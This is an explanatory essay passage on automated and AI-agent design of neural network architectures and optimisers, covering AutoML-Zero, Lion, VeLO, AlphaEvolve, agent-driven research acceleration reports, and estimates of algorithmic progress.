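In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for short programs built from a set of 65 basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers. Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from an example. The programs started empty and evolved. The computer repeatedly picked the best program from a random handful, copied it with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

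The search scored programs by how accurately they told apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. It found small neural networks trained by gradient descent, although its set of operations did not include gradients. It later added multiplication between inputs, rescaled gradients and averaged weights. The best program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. This was a demonstration, and the program could not compete with the large networks that engineers used.

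The optimiser Lion came from a similar search with a much more advanced starting point. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, began with the code for AdamW and let evolution modify it, using small training tasks to score each version. They then removed redundant statements from the winning program by hand, which left

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\text{sign}(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g)+\lambda\theta\big),\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)g$$

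where $g$ is the gradient and $m$ a running average of gradients. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount, as in sign descent. Lion stores one running average instead of AdamW's two, so it needs less memory. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of vision transformers by up to two percentage points, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. It did not become the universal choice, however. DeepSeek picked Muon for V4, and people designed Muon.

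A learned optimiser replaces the update formula with a neural network that receives gradients and outputs weight updates. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained one, called VeLO, on a wide variety of small training problems, using about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. They reported that VeLO needed no tuning, but it did poorly on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on very long runs. In an independent test, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk and colleagues (2023) found that VeLO did have a setting that needed tuning, and that it was neither faster nor reliably better than ordinary optimisers. Developers of large language models have not adopted VeLO.

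AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The language models then suggest edits, and the system keeps promising versions to edit further. Google put several of the results into use, including a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made the operation 23% faster and shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. This is automated design, but it doesn't change the inductive bias, because the faster code computes the same function.

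### What AI agents do in research

General-purpose agents can also edit training code, run experiments and interpret the results without a purpose-built search program. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat, a small open language model, for about two days. The agent tested changes in short training runs, which were scored by the loss on held-out text. Karpathy reported that it found about 20 improvements, all of which also helped a model twice as deep. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

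Several of these changes altered biases described in earlier sections. The agent found that the query-key normalisation lacked a multiplier, and it adjusted the weight decay, the initial weights and the settings of AdamW. People had already invented all of these kinds of choice, so the case shows that an agent can find a better combination of known methods, which is also much of what engineers do.

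At the large companies, agents do far more work than they did a year ago, but little of it seems to be design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Much of the growth in the agents' output came from code, technical help and monitoring, while high-level planning remained a very small share. People still decided which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, they had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

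In November, OpenAI published a second report, on how unevenly agents perform across tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Neither job determines what a network learns easily, so the figures are a poor guide to how well agents design architectures.

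According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluator METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks grew before and after October 2025. Growth was 1.9 times as fast in the later period. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this.

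Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that 80% is too high because faster researchers also need more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress}\propto(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Doubling both labour and compute for experiments doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with the help from AI, less than half of the acceleration would be due to AI labour. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute for experiments could still have contributed. How much of the acceleration to attribute to each input is partly a matter of convention, since the extra labour and the extra experiments depend on each other.

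None of these reports describes a new architecture or optimiser that an agent proposed and a leading company adopted. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because companies keep such details secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

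### How much better designs are worth

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 times as efficient each year. Their later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates that efficiency has recently grown about sixfold a year.

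Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, so together they explained a gain of less than 100-fold.

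Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The two architectures have different scaling exponents, so the benefit depends on model size. For example, if one architecture needs $C$ operations to reach a certain loss and another needs $C^{0.9}$, the saving is tenfold when $C$ is $10^{10}$ and a hundredfold when $C$ is $10^{20}$. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain for the largest models. For small models, progress had been much slower than people thought.

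On this estimate, the transformer, which people designed in 2017, contributed more than all the other innovations combined. Automated search usually compares candidates at a small scale to save money, so a search that compared small LSTMs with small transformers could have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

Training after pretraining has contributed a lot to more recent gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He also warns that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same article, lists examples from OpenAI.

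| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points, and o3 scores well above GPT-4.5 even though o3's loss is higher. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. These are large effects of a change in training method, but they don't come from inductive bias alone, because reinforcement learning also gives a model new tasks and rewards to learn from.

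### Whose design a search result is

When a program proposes the design, people still choose the objective, the evaluation and the compute budget, and each choice can change the result. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the network that ranked first of four after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600, so the choice of training length affects which candidate is selected. The experimental conditions also changed which algorithms evolved in AutoML-Zero. With few training examples, evolution added noise inside the network, much as dropout does, and with few training steps it found a learning rate that decreases over time. Agents built on language models also depend on people for their knowledge of architectures and optimisers, which they learned from research that people mostly wrote.

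A method found by automated search can count as learned even though people set up the search. When a network learns to detect edges, people write the loss, collect the data and pay for the computing, yet the edge detectors count as learned because nobody specified them. By the same standard, AutoML-Zero learned gradient descent. Nor are an AI agent's proposals human just because it studied human research, since engineers also learn from other people's papers and get credit for what they add.

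The reply works best for results that the search space did not already contain in some form. Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent network for text, and the first few steps of the winning network resembled those of an LSTM. But they had modelled the memory in their search space on the LSTM, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the search would have found this design independently. Gradient descent in AutoML-Zero is a better example of discovery, even though people had divided the programs into separate parts for predicting and learning.

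When an agent can rewrite any part of a training program, people set almost no fixed limits on which designs it can try. They influence its designs mainly through the score it is asked to improve and the text it was trained on. Researchers could test the influence of the text by training agents on different research literatures, then giving them the same score and budget. If the agents arrived at the same design, the problem would be a better explanation for it than the literature.

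Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of AI research that AI itself performs. This would help to track automation, but it measures who does the work, who may not be who chose the inductive biases. If an AI agent wrote and ran all the code for an architecture that a person had thought of, the bias would still be that person's choice.
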